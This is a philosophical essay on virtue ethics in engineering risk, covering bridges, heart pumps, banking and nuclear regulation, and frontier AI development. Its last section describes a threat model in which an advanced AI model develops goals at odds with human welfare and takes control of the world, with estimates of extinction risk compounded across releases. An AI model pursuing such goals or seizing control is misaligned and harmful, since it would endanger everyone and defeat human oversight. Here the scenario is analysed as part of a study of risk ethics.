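Their claim about roles is more convincing. A person who identifies with a role acquires reasons to act that other people don't have. If a passer-by notices a crack in a bridge, she does enough by reporting it. The engineer responsible for inspecting the bridge may have to get it closed, even if she loses the contract. Ross and Athanassoulis therefore hold that the right decision for an engineer may differ from the right decision for a sensible and compassionate person in general.

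Their main example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose petrol tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. They say Ford estimated that a redesign would cost $137 million and compensating victims $49.5 million, and left the car as it was. This famous account is misleading. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the figures come from a document Ford had prepared for the safety regulator about fuel leaks in rollovers. They covered 12.5 million vehicles of all makes, at $11 per vehicle for the fix, and used the regulator's value for a human life. So they don't show how Ford's managers reasoned about the Pinto's tank.

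Ross and Athanassoulis also tell a story that doesn't depend on those figures. By 1971 a Ford engineer named Lou Tubben was so worried about petrol tanks that he asked to give a presentation on a safer design. His boss agreed and invited all the company's engineers and the main production planners, but only Tubben and his boss turned up.

Ross and Athanassoulis admire Tubben because he cared about safety for its own sake, and they credit his professional training. But the engineers who stayed away presumably had much the same training. Tubben's good character also made no difference to the car, because he had no power to change the tank. Ross and Athanassoulis say Ford undermined the engineer's role. If so, the obvious remedy is to give engineers more authority, which would have helped Tubben more than any improvement in his character.

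Other writers give engineers a smaller part. In his Structure magazine column *Risk and Responsibility*, Schmidt reports that Ibo van de Poel and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist expect scientists to assess risks, officials and executives to manage and communicate them, and engineers to keep them at or below an acceptable level. Schmidt objects that engineers must also help to set that level. He notes that people outside the profession can help write technical standards, but thinks each engineer still has to judge whether the standard is good enough for the case at hand.

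### What virtues would an engineer need?

Schmidt takes three virtues from the engineer Gene Moriarty and matches each to a task. Engineers should assess risks objectively, manage them with care and communicate them honestly. With the heart pump, Anna would be objective if she investigated the drop in flow despite her eagerness to start. She would show care by choosing safeguards with the patients in mind, and honesty by telling them about the remaining danger.

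Structure magazine's *The Moral Virtues of Engineering* recommends finding the virtues by starting from the people at risk and considering how they would not want engineers to behave. This is sensible, partly because it makes the list less likely to flatter engineers, and partly because outsiders notice dangers that specialists have stopped seeing. For example, a patient may worry about what happens to the pump in a power cut when the engineers are all thinking about clots.

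Schmidt's own account of expertise, however, creates a difficulty for the argument from discretion. He follows Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described how beginners apply rules while experts simply see what needs doing. He adds that people are competent only in particular fields, and that in unfamiliar circumstances even experts fall back on rules and maxims. A new technology is an unfamiliar circumstance, so the argument relies on expert judgement just where experts have least of it. Similarly, the chemical manager learned little about explosions from her thirty years of experience.

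A virtue ethicist can answer that some virtues transfer better than others. An engineer who moves from bridges to brain implants loses most of her ability to spot danger, but she can still report a bad test result and admit what she doesn't know. The fourth premise should probably rely on these abilities, though they are less impressive than an expert's intuition.

### Caution and innovation

Making anything new requires taking risks, so innovation can conflict with caution. Steen and colleagues address this conflict in what European policy makers call responsible innovation, in which innovators and the people they affect respond to one another's concerns while the work is still going on. The term combines the care and slowness suggested by "responsible" with the speed and daring suggested by "innovation".

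Steen and colleagues propose two groups of virtues: justice, anticipation, humility and inclusion for responsibility, and courage, dedication, curiosity and creativity for innovation. People use practical wisdom to choose the virtues a situation calls for and keep them in balance. Different members of a team can also contribute different virtues. In one of their examples, Anne is good at spotting problems and Baz at imagining solutions. In another, a man's courage gets a project started, and his colleagues supply the care and flexibility it needs towards the end.

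Sharing out the virtues is useful because nobody has to be good at everything, but it doesn't settle what to do if Anne wants to stop the project and Baz wants to continue. Steen and colleagues would leave that choice to practical wisdom. Following Aristotle, they say that practical wisdom cannot err if someone exercises it properly, but they admit that nobody can observe whether a person has done so. A project leader who is told to use practical wisdom therefore learns only that she should decide correctly.

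They suggest that people can learn from admirable innovators such as Marie Curie, who helped develop mobile X-ray units. Curie also handled radioactive material for years with little protection, and died of a blood disease that radiation probably caused. A young scientist who admired her would need to know which of her habits to copy. Innovators also tend to become famous when their risks pay off, so a list of exemplars will leave out equally bold people who failed. If Athanassoulis is right that results don't show whether a decision was good, this is an awkward way to learn which risks are reasonable.

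Carvalho (2026) argues in *Vulnerabilidade como uma categoria-chave para o design virtuoso* that designers should build their work around human and natural vulnerability from the start, rather than treat it as a side effect to correct afterwards. The designer of a banking app, for example, would begin with the customer who can't read the screen or who has a controlling husband. Carvalho presents his thesis as a programme, and designers who adopted it would still need to decide what to do when a feature that protects one customer, such as letting a relative see the account, exposes another.

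### Hagendorff's virtues for AI practitioners

By 2020 companies, governments and researchers had published dozens of lists of principles for artificial intelligence, most of them voluntary. Hagendorff argued that these lists changed little. He cited an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018), who gave 11 short ethical cases to 63 students and 105 professional software developers. Participants told to consider their profession's code of ethics made much the same decisions as the others.

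Hagendorff proposed changing the people instead. He took the principles that recur in surveys of the guidelines and identified four traits that would lead someone to satisfy them without being told. A just developer will try to avoid discrimination, an honest one will be open about a system's faults, a responsible one will feel answerable for its effects, and a caring one will protect people's safety and privacy. He added prudence, which helps people to recognise their own biases, and fortitude, which helps them to resist pressure from bosses, colleagues and deadlines. A developer with fortitude would insist on a pilot study even if her manager wanted to release a risky product at once.

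It is somewhat odd to derive virtues from the principles they are supposed to improve on. Hagendorff himself complained that the guidelines concentrate on problems that already have technical solutions. If they neglect a danger, his method gives no reason to look for a virtue that would deal with it. He also cited evidence that professors of ethics behave no better than other people, which counts against his first practical measure, teaching developers about the virtues. He had better support for another measure, reducing time pressure, since Darley and Batson's seminary students were less likely to help a stranger when they were in a hurry.

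A revised version of his paper appeared in a philosophy journal in 2022. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so developers there no longer have only voluntary principles and their own characters to guide them. None of the developers interviewed in 2022 mentioned consulting a code of ethics, which supports his doubts about such codes. But those who left their team or company when they felt unable to do what was right showed fortitude.

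### Solar geoengineering and the charge of hubris

Critics of technology often accuse its promoters of hubris, an arrogant confidence in their own powers. Solar geoengineering is a good test of whether this accusation adds anything to an ordinary assessment of harms and consent. In its best-known form, aircraft would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Scientists know this can work because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar, lowering the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius the next year. But the particles could also change rainfall, and they would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the flights stopped suddenly after many years, much of the masked warming would arrive within a decade or two.

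Clive Hamilton, an Australian philosopher, criticises such plans in *Earthmasters* (2013). He thinks they reflect the same confidence in human mastery over nature that helped to cause the problem. A defender could reply that only the effects matter, so the engineers' arrogance would be irrelevant if the particles would save more people than they would kill and the world's governments agreed to the plan.

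As with Ben's bonus, arrogance alone wouldn't make the programme less permissible if its effects and the agreement were the same. But the public would learn about the effects largely from the people who had studied and promoted the programme. If those people are overconfident, their estimates will probably be too optimistic. The charge of hubris can therefore be a reason to distrust their assessment of harms, and the assessment can't itself correct for their overconfidence.

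Hubris can also lead people to overlook a risk. If the chance of a war or political collapse that would end the flights is 0.5% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A planner who assumes a hundred years of uninterrupted cooperation may have an excellent climate model and still miss one of the main dangers. The virtue of humility, which Vallor describes as recognising the real limits of our knowledge and ability, would help the planner notice it.

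In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment. The flight would have released no particles, so it would have passed almost any assessment of physical harm. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in four countries, objected to the technology's dangers and to the lack of consultation. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. One can state the Council's complaint about consultation without mentioning anyone's character, but people who took their own limits seriously would have been more likely to consult the Saami first.

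The accusation of hubris is also easy to misuse. Someone who opposes all research into geoengineering because she is certain that countries will cut their emissions in time may be overconfident too, and people in the hottest places will suffer if she is wrong. A critic who accuses a team of hubris should therefore be able to say what it ought to have done differently, such as paying independent scientists to look for mistakes or agreeing in advance on when to stop. If no precaution would satisfy him, he objects to the technology rather than to the team's character. Hamilton might accept this, and say that people shouldn't try to control the climate even if it were safe and everyone agreed. But that principle would seem to forbid damming a river too, unless scale makes the difference.

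### Can experts' virtues replace public consent?

Even good engineers impose risks on people who didn't choose to take them. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine principles that philosophers and risk analysts have proposed for deciding which risks are acceptable. They concern things like consent, fair distribution and whether people can repair the damage. None mentions the character of whoever imposes the risk.

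One of the nine, from Maheshwari and Nyholm, is particularly awkward for virtue ethicists. It makes a risk acceptable to the extent that it gives nobody arbitrary power over the safe options open to the people who would bear the harm. An engineer whom no one can overrule has this power even if she always uses it kindly, and her neighbours could do nothing if she changed her mind or retired. Van de Poel also holds that public decisions, such as closing schools in a pandemic, must be justified by moral reasons. Saying that a wise person would make the same decision doesn't justify it unless we also give that person's reasons.

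Schmidt might answer that people already rely on engineers to handle risks for them, a reliance Structure magazine describes as tacit. People do rely on engineers, but someone who drives over the only bridge into town hasn't consented to its design by doing so.

A better answer is that virtuous engineers would seek consent. Steen and colleagues count inclusion among the virtues and imagine a physicist, Rachel, who organises meetings with citizens to learn what they need from her energy project. Yet citizens shouldn't have to depend on Rachel's good nature to be heard. Hagendorff suggests that public participation can make up for failures of virtue, but it seems at least as important when the experts would have decided well on their own, because people have a claim to a say in what happens to them.

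Consent can't settle everything either. If every person on Earth could veto both solar geoengineering and further warming, neither could be permitted. Governments would still have to use their discretion to decide whom to consult, what to tell them and how much opposition should count as a refusal, and they would need fairness and honesty to do this well.

### Individuals, institutions and cultures

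Another objection is that talk of virtue blames individuals for what institutions do. René von Schomberg, an early advocate of responsible innovation, thinks that an ethics of individual intentions and consequences is unsuitable for innovation. Steen and colleagues reply that anyone who wants a system to become more inclusive has to ask the people who partly control it. This is true, but it matters a great deal which people one asks. A firm asks the wrong people if it sends its junior engineers on a course about courage while its directors go on rewarding speed.

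According to Structure magazine, Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist recommend combining three remedies for the problem of many hands: cultivating people's willingness to take responsibility, agreeing on a fair procedure for dividing it, and designing institutions that encourage it. This combination also answers the objection that virtue ethicists excuse institutions, provided that nobody uses the first remedy as a substitute for the other two.

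Cultures also disagree about virtue, which is a problem when engineers sell their products all over the world. Vallor responds by drawing on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, which she thinks share a practice of moral self-cultivation even though they describe the good life differently. This offers some reassurance, but people who share a practice can still disagree about a particular case. Two companies may both value humility, but one may think it requires a young engineer to defer to her seniors, and the other that it requires her seniors to listen to her. MacIntyre, whom Carvalho cites, thought even Aristotle's picture of virtue gave too much weight to the viewpoint of men who considered themselves superior and self-sufficient. A designer with that outlook would be unlikely to consult the people who depend on him.

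People may disagree less about vices than about virtues. Probably no moral tradition admires an engineer for hiding a failed safety test from the machine's users. Agreement on such cases would be enough to condemn Midgley's demonstration for the reporters, but not to decide whether governments should cool the planet.

### Replacing rules or adding to them

If virtue replaced rules, good engineers could depart from a standard whenever they judged it best. Schmidt sometimes seems drawn to this idea when he criticises detailed codes, although he also says that beginners need rules to learn from. Steen and colleagues say that virtue is "not a panacea" and that people should combine it with legislation, standards and codes of conduct.

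The argument from discretion supports only this more modest view. It begins with gaps in the rules, so it gives no reason to ignore a good rule where one exists. An engineer who is sure of her calculations shouldn't divide the strength of a beam by 1.3 when the standard requires 1.67. But she should notice if the building is so unusual that 1.67 isn't enough.

One could generalise this by letting engineers decide on their own to be more cautious than the rules require, but not less. This would guard against overconfidence, but it would also keep some bad rules in force, because an old standard may forbid a safer new design. An engineer who believes her design is safer can apply for an exception and show her evidence to people who gain nothing from the project. Applying will take time, and if she is right, people will keep using the more dangerous design in the meantime.

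## Can organisations have good character, and can regulators test for it?

An engineer who applies for an exception to a safety standard usually does so on behalf of a company, and many other people will have worked on her design. The design may fail even if each of them did a decent job. A virtue ethicist judging the risk must then decide whose character to examine.

### The problem of many hands

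The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in 1980. As Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist describe it, the different actions of many people together cause a harm that none of them directly caused or wanted. The public feels that somebody must be responsible, yet nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

This can happen even when everyone is careful. Suppose twenty teams each build one part of a machine, and each has good reason to be 99% sure that its part is safe. If the risks are independent, the chance that all twenty parts are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Each team may think a 1% risk acceptable, but the company is selling a machine with about an 18% chance of containing a dangerous part.

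The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a case in which three employees have to decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They agree to install it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable. Each employee thinks a different condition fails, so all three are against the device. But each condition has two votes out of three, so if they vote on the conditions separately, they will install it. Pettit concludes that a group can be responsible for a decision for which no individual is responsible.

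His employees end up safer than they meant to be, but the same procedure can produce the opposite result. Suppose Anna, Ben and Nadia agree to release a product only if it has passed its tests, its alarms work and the company could recall it quickly. Anna doubts only the tests, Ben only the alarms and Nadia only the recall plan. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and they release the product even though all three think they should hold it back.

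Pettit's conclusion seems too lenient on the people who voted. Once they see the result, any of them could point out that nobody in the room wants to release the product. Someone who keeps quiet because the vote was fair has herself contributed to the danger.

### Three responses

Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist's first suggestion is to cultivate responsibility as a virtue. A responsible person feels that it is up to her to deal with a danger, even if she has to sacrifice something, and doesn't leave it to others. If harm occurs anyway, she tries to limit it instead of protecting herself from blame. She would speak up after the vote. But Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist admit that it is less clear how this virtue works when people act collectively, since they can hide behind the group. Responsibility also doesn't help the twenty teams much unless one of them thinks to multiply the probabilities.

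Another response is to agree on a procedure for dividing up responsibility. Neelke Doorn, drawing on Rawls, applies this idea to research networks, which often have no boss and no clear division of tasks. Engineers who disagree about what responsibility means may still accept the same procedure as fair. They could use it to assign someone to add up the twenty risks. But even if the procedure is fair, that person may be unable to do anything about the total, just as Lou Tubben couldn't change Ford's petrol tank.

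That is a reason to change the institution too. The sociologist Raymond Boudon argued that unintended collective effects are more common where people merely depend on one another, as in a market, than where they hold roles with recognised duties. A company can create the role of safety officer and give its holder the power to stop a release. The officer still needs the courage to use that power, but relying on one person whom the company can choose and protect is easier than making everyone courageous.

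### Careful staff and a reckless schedule

Suppose Anna's company has promised hospitals new software for the heart pump on the first of every month, but testing it thoroughly takes six weeks. Its twenty careful engineers test what they can and list what they haven't tested. A manager condenses their lists into one page for the directors, who read that there are no known faults, which is true. Nobody involved wants to hurt a patient.

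On one view, a group has a virtue if most of its members have it. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, calls this view summativist. It implies that Anna's company is careful, but this would not reassure patients who have the company's pumps in their chests.

An organisation's character could instead consist in its stable procedures, its incentives and how it handles warnings. Ryan and Meghan Byerly propose that a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave in the ways characteristic of that virtue. By this standard, Anna's company is reckless, because it is disposed to release software on the first of the month whatever the tests show, and would still be if twenty equally careful engineers replaced the present ones.

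But reliable behaviour doesn't seem to be enough for a virtue. A company might release its products slowly only because its testing machine keeps breaking down, and we wouldn't call it careful for that. Sandberg makes a similar point about markets, where traders may make a society prosperous without any of them aiming to. Miranda Fricker's account avoids this problem by requiring the members of a group to commit to a good end because it is good, as well as to achieve it reliably.

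Sean Cordell thinks that a group's virtue consists only in the attitudes and motives that individuals have as members of the group. Anna may be a careful person who, as an employee, has come to accept the schedule as unavoidable. Cordell can then criticise the company without supposing that it has a mind of its own. His view fits less well if the engineers object every month and the directors, who inherited the schedule, see only the one-page summary, because the summary then explains the danger better than anyone's motives do.

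A regulator should look at the procedures first, because they are the best guide to what the company will do next month. The engineers' characters matter too, because one of them may insist on showing the directors the full list.

### Can humanity be imprudent?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies the language of virtue to humanity as a whole. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species survives for about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. Like an adolescent, it is quickly growing stronger and neglects long-term costs for short-term benefits. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes of "civilizational virtues and vices". Sandberg's candidates for such virtues include patience, caution and honesty about the state of the world.

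The obvious objection is that humanity isn't an agent. Ord concedes that it isn't a coherent one, but replies that no collective agent is, and people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This reply is too quick, because nobody can direct or punish humanity as they can a company. The directors of Anna's company could change the schedule by next month, and a court could fine the company if they didn't.

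Sandberg defends Ord by pointing to agreements such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments promised to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thinks humanity may slowly be becoming an agent, though he calls its current ability to govern itself questionable. Ord also allows a more modest reading, in which talk of humanity's vices is only a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. Calling humanity impatient could then simply mean that voters and governments neglect dangers that are decades away.

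Even on this reading, the comparison with an adolescent can mislead. A boy who takes up smoking mostly endangers his own later self. When one generation risks a catastrophe for the sake of growth, it gets the benefit, but later generations may suffer the harm. Calling this imprudence makes it sound as if the generation were risking only its own future, when it is imposing a risk on others, which raises a question of justice.

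### Fit and proper bankers

Regulators who test character have mostly tested individuals. A British bank can't appoint a chief executive or other senior manager until the regulators agree that the candidate is "fit and proper". They consider the candidate's honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness. Their evidence includes a criminal record check, references covering the past six years and sometimes an interview. They can later fine or ban a manager who turns out to be unfit.

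A case from before the present regime began in 2016 shows how hard it is to test for character. In 2010 the regulator interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, and let him become chairman of the Co-operative Bank. In 2013 the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers told Members of Parliament that it had assets of £3 billion when it had about £47 billion. He was banned in 2018 for sexual calls and messages on his work phone and email account, and for discussing illegal drugs by email.

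The other case concerns Jonathan Burrows, a managing director at the fund manager BlackRock, who had repeatedly avoided paying his full train fare to London. The regulator banned him in 2014 for lacking honesty and integrity. A situationist like Doris might say that his fare-dodging showed only how he behaved on trains. Neither man was banned for a reckless financial decision. Regulators seem to have punished the misconduct they could prove, which may have had little to do with how well either man handled other people's money.

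Another part of the regime relies less on character. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager if something goes wrong in their area and they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many couldn't get at their money. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't made sure the main supplier was prepared. The written statements reduce the problem of many hands, since everyone knows in advance who must answer for what.

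It is less clear how much the regime has changed behaviour. Nearly all the firms the regulator surveyed for a 2020 review said it had helped, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that. Nobody knows how many reckless managers the fitness test has kept out. The Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025) opened a consultation on changing the rules.

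### Risk culture in finance

In *Virtue and risk culture in finance*, Asher and Wilcox (2015) argue that many avoidable financial disasters come more from leaders' lack of virtue than from a lack of formal risk management. They use "risk culture" to mean the routines, norms and outlooks that govern how people in a firm take and limit risks.

Asher and Wilcox give the example of the Australian insurer HIH, which collapsed in 2001. The judge who investigated found "blind faith in a leadership that was ill-equipped for the task", and reported that people had hidden, filtered or sanitised unpleasant information. Asher and Wilcox say that HIH's risk systems were adequate but its managers wouldn't listen. At National Australia Bank, young traders learned from their colleagues to treat risk controls as tripwires to get around.

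Asher and Wilcox match common failings in risk culture to virtues. For example, disregarding breaches shows a lack of integrity, rejecting criticism shows a lack of wisdom, and fear shows a lack of courage. They object to paying managers large bonuses for results, which they compare to punishing only the dangerous drivers who crash. They also think high pay makes a dominant chief executive harder to question. They say regulators should use their "fit and proper" powers to make sure that enough senior people have the experience to challenge such a chief executive, and should ban the worst offenders.

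They also want regulators to remove many detailed rules, arguing that rules don't make people virtuous. They offer no data to show that firms would behave better with fewer rules, and a later case counts against the proposal. They had complained that the Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, boasted about its risk systems in its 2013 annual report without discussing any risks. Their suspicion proved justified in 2017, when the authorities sued the bank, partly for reporting more than 53,000 large cash deposits late. But the authorities could prove the lateness only because a detailed rule required the reports.

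The banking regulator then commissioned an inquiry into the bank's culture. The panel studied internal documents, interviewed directors and staff, and concluded that years of financial success had made the bank complacent. As a sanction, the regulator required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. It lifted the last of this requirement in 2022, after the bank carried out a long list of reforms. The inquiry is a better model for testing character than an interview with one candidate, because the panel could compare what managers said with what they had written to each other. But the inquiry began only after the misconduct became known.

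### The character of a nuclear operator

The U.S. Code's *License applications* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide what it needs to know about an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, citizenship and "character". The applicant is normally a company, so the Commission has had to work out what a company's character is. The Commission says it may consider whether the company's organisation is adequate and whether its management has integrity, and that the managers' past performance may help to show whether the company will obey the rules in future.

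Under the U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses*, the Commission may revoke a licence because of a material false statement in the application, which is much easier to prove than bad character. It may also revoke a licence if it discovers something that would have justified refusing the application.

In the 1980s, opponents of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, argued that the utility building it lacked the competence and character to run it. According to an NRC document, the licensing board still had to hear evidence about a consultant's report on the contractor's engineering and about how the utility and its new contractors had performed since the earlier hearings. The objection delayed the project but did not stop it, and the plant's two reactors went into service in 1988 and 1989.

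The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where one of two reactors partly melted down in 1979, is a harder case. In 1981 some operators cheated in their licensing examinations, and in 1984 the company that had run the plant admitted a charge over safety tests falsified before the accident. The undamaged reactor was still allowed to restart in 1985, run by a new company with the same owner. Whether the restart was reasonable depends on where an organisation's character lies. If it lies in the managers, replacing them was the right remedy, but if it lies in habits and incentives, the regulator should have wanted evidence that these had changed too.

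### Safety-culture reviews

Reviews of safety culture try to find out whether an organisation has good character. Reviewers survey and interview staff, watch meetings and check what happened to earlier warnings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 list of the traits of a good safety culture includes a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. These traits resemble virtues, but the list is a policy statement, and nobody can lose a licence merely for falling short of it.

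The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows why regulators became interested. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator's performance indicators had shown no problem. The company later accepted that its managers had put production ahead of safety, and it had to show that its safety culture had improved before it could restart the reactor in 2004.

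Some evidence suggests that such reviews measure something real. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 2,900 workers at 63 American nuclear sites, and found that sites with better survey results tended to do better on several other measures of safety. The link with later performance was less certain, and a well-run plant may simply have happier staff. Asher and Wilcox report that automatic reactor shutdowns fell by 90% after the industry learned the lessons of Three Mile Island. One lesson was that operators should think together about preventing problems instead of following rules to avoid prosecution. But the industry also changed its equipment and training in those years, so one can't credit the whole fall to culture.

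### Would such tests suit AI developers?

Recent American proposals for regulating frontier AI borrow parts of these regimes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a plan for rules that would apply to the companies themselves, and it counts five to ten such companies in the United States. A plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) focuses on documents. It would set minimum federal standards for the safety framework that every large developer publishes to explain how it will manage the most serious risks.

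Neither plan is built around the fitness of the people in charge. A government could add such a test, and its officials could get to know each company well because there are so few. But they would have no way to check whether the test worked, because an AI regulator might have only a few dozen managers to compare, where a bank regulator has thousands, and the disasters it most wants to prevent may never have happened. Officials might also be reluctant ever to take a step as drastic as refusing one applicant out of five.

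The many-hands remedies look easier to transfer. A law could require each company to name the person who answers for a release and to record who raised doubts about it. Anna's company might have an excellent safety framework, but it would look much worse under this rule than under a review of that framework.

### Can anyone verify character?

People with something to gain can pretend to be good. Ord has warned that bad character can turn a person's large impact into large harm, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he cited Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried would probably have done well in an interview about integrity. He drove a modest car, promised to give away his fortune and asked Congress to regulate his industry. After FTX collapsed in 2022, he agreed with a journalist that his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, and a jury later convicted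 him of fraud.

Even a good test would make many mistakes if few candidates were reckless. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 candidates are reckless, and that the test fails 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Four reckless candidates pass, while 16 fail along with 98 others, so only about 14% of those who fail are reckless. This is a good argument for Asher and Wilcox's suggestion of banning proven offenders, although a ban is little use if the first offence is a catastrophe.

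Assessors may also be biased. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the security clearance of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, citing defects in his character. He had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and had made enemies on the Commission. In 2022 the American government cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair. ARI complains that the Trump administration already blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A vague test of character would give any government a respectable reason to punish companies it disliked. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but officials would still have to judge what counts as integrity.

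Many people would prefer to audit what a company has done. An auditor can check how often staff raised a warning, how long they waited for an answer and how often the company delayed a release after a bad test. She can also compare what managers told the regulator with what they told each other. Ross and Athanassoulis could welcome such audits because they regard each risk as part of a pattern, and a record shows the pattern better than an interview does.

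Records can mislead too. Auditors approved FTX's accounts for 2021. A company with few warnings on file may be very safe, or its staff may be afraid to write them down. Once managers know what the auditor counts, they can produce more of it. One remedy would be to test the company without notice, much as airport authorities send people through security with fake weapons. A regulator could have someone plant a harmless fault in Anna's software and see whether the directors heard about it before the first of the month.

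An Aristotelian would point out that a company may pass all these audits only because it fears the regulator. This motive matters more for deciding how closely to watch the company than for deciding whether it may release a product. If its managers behave well only under inspection, the regulator has to keep inspecting and has to know what to look for. With a new technology she often won't know, so she will depend on someone inside the company to tell her about a danger she hasn't thought to ask about.

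## What does the account imply for building advanced AI?

Anna's company has already decided to sell a heart pump, and a regulator can only ask how carefully it does so. Companies that develop advanced AI still have to decide whether to build a more capable system at all. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that most work on AI ethics skips this decision by assuming that such systems are desirable and addressing only how to give them human values.

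In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström concludes, without appealing to virtue, that what the leading AI companies are doing is morally impermissible.

### A taxi driver and a chief executive

You are in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Altman hoped to give millions of people a useful product, but the danger was that the model would be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all.

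This fear rests on two claims. The first is that engineers could build, perhaps soon, a machine that far surpasses people in the abilities needed to take over the world. The second is that unless they succeed in giving it goals that suit us, it may develop very different ones and put them ahead of human welfare. Häggström admits that reasonable people can disagree about the timing.

Häggström also points out three differences between the cases, and thinks all three require more restraint of Altman than of the driver. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, the possible benefits and harms are much larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people he may be endangering. But the higher stakes also seem to be a reason for less restraint, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. When everybody's life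 is at stake, a slightly better chatbot may be worth no more than five minutes in a taxi, but a system that could cure most diseases would be worth much more.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the danger widely known, argues along these lines in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, quotes Bostrom's reminder that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people alive now. He adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that we would have to weigh other important factors before deciding which timing was best overall.

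A surgical patient accepts the risk for himself, however, and patients differ in how much risk they have reason to accept. Suppose that success would give everyone another hundred years of life and failure would kill everyone at once. A woman with five years left gains expected years of life if the chance of failure is below 95%. Her grandson, with sixty years left, gains only if it is below 40%. If the chance of failure is 60%, she has reason to want the operation and he has reason to refuse it, but the surgeon must operate on both or neither.

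### How much risk is too much?

Nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Häggström wouldn't object to an AI release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since he thinks he runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. At one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000. He takes that figure very seriously but won't base a prohibition on it alone, because he shares the common doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. His case for prohibition relies on the risk being far larger, and he judges that it is already at least 10%.

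Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, thinks people will have to set their own limits. He uses "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept, and says his own might be as high as 0.02 in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Separately from this limit, he estimates a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favours continuing with extreme caution.

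A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, even if people take the gamble only once. Häggström warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carry an independent 2% risk, the probability that humanity survives all of them is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

so extinction has become slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2%, developers would have to keep each one below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

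The risks may not be independent. If every model depends on the same safety method, and the method works for all of them or for none, later releases may add little to the danger of the first. But later models will be more capable, so each may be more dangerous than the one before. We shouldn't treat 49% as a forecast, but it shows what can happen when people judge releases one at a time. The problem gets worse if seven companies make five releases each, because every board can calculate that its own models leave humanity a 90% chance of survival, and none has any reason to calculate the total.

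Ross and Athanassoulis's emphasis on patterns is most useful here. A director who accepts a 2% risk of extinction once might have an extraordinary reason. If she accepts it every few months, she has a policy, which she has to justify even if each release looks defensible on its own. She also can't justify it by pointing to her record. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without causing extinction, but a release with a 2% risk would turn out the same way 49 times out of 50.

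### Who decides, and for whom?

People who write about virtue and AI mostly discuss how developers should work. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) recommends honesty about what models can do, humility about what developers don't know, and prudence about new risks. In an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, Robin Phillips asks what habits engineers and managers would need to steer technology companies in a humane direction. Neither addresses whether someone with these qualities would build advanced AI at all. Athanassoulis and Ross wrote long before GPT-5, but we can apply their approach to the risk of building it.

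A few executives make the decisions about advanced AI, and everyone alive could be harmed by them. The executives would die with the rest of us in a catastrophe, and everyone could benefit from new medicines, so the risks and benefits are partly shared. But the executives and their investors are already getting money, fame and power, while a farmer in Malawi faces the same danger and has to wait for benefits that may never reach her. An executive who says that we all share the risk is leaving out this difference in rewards.

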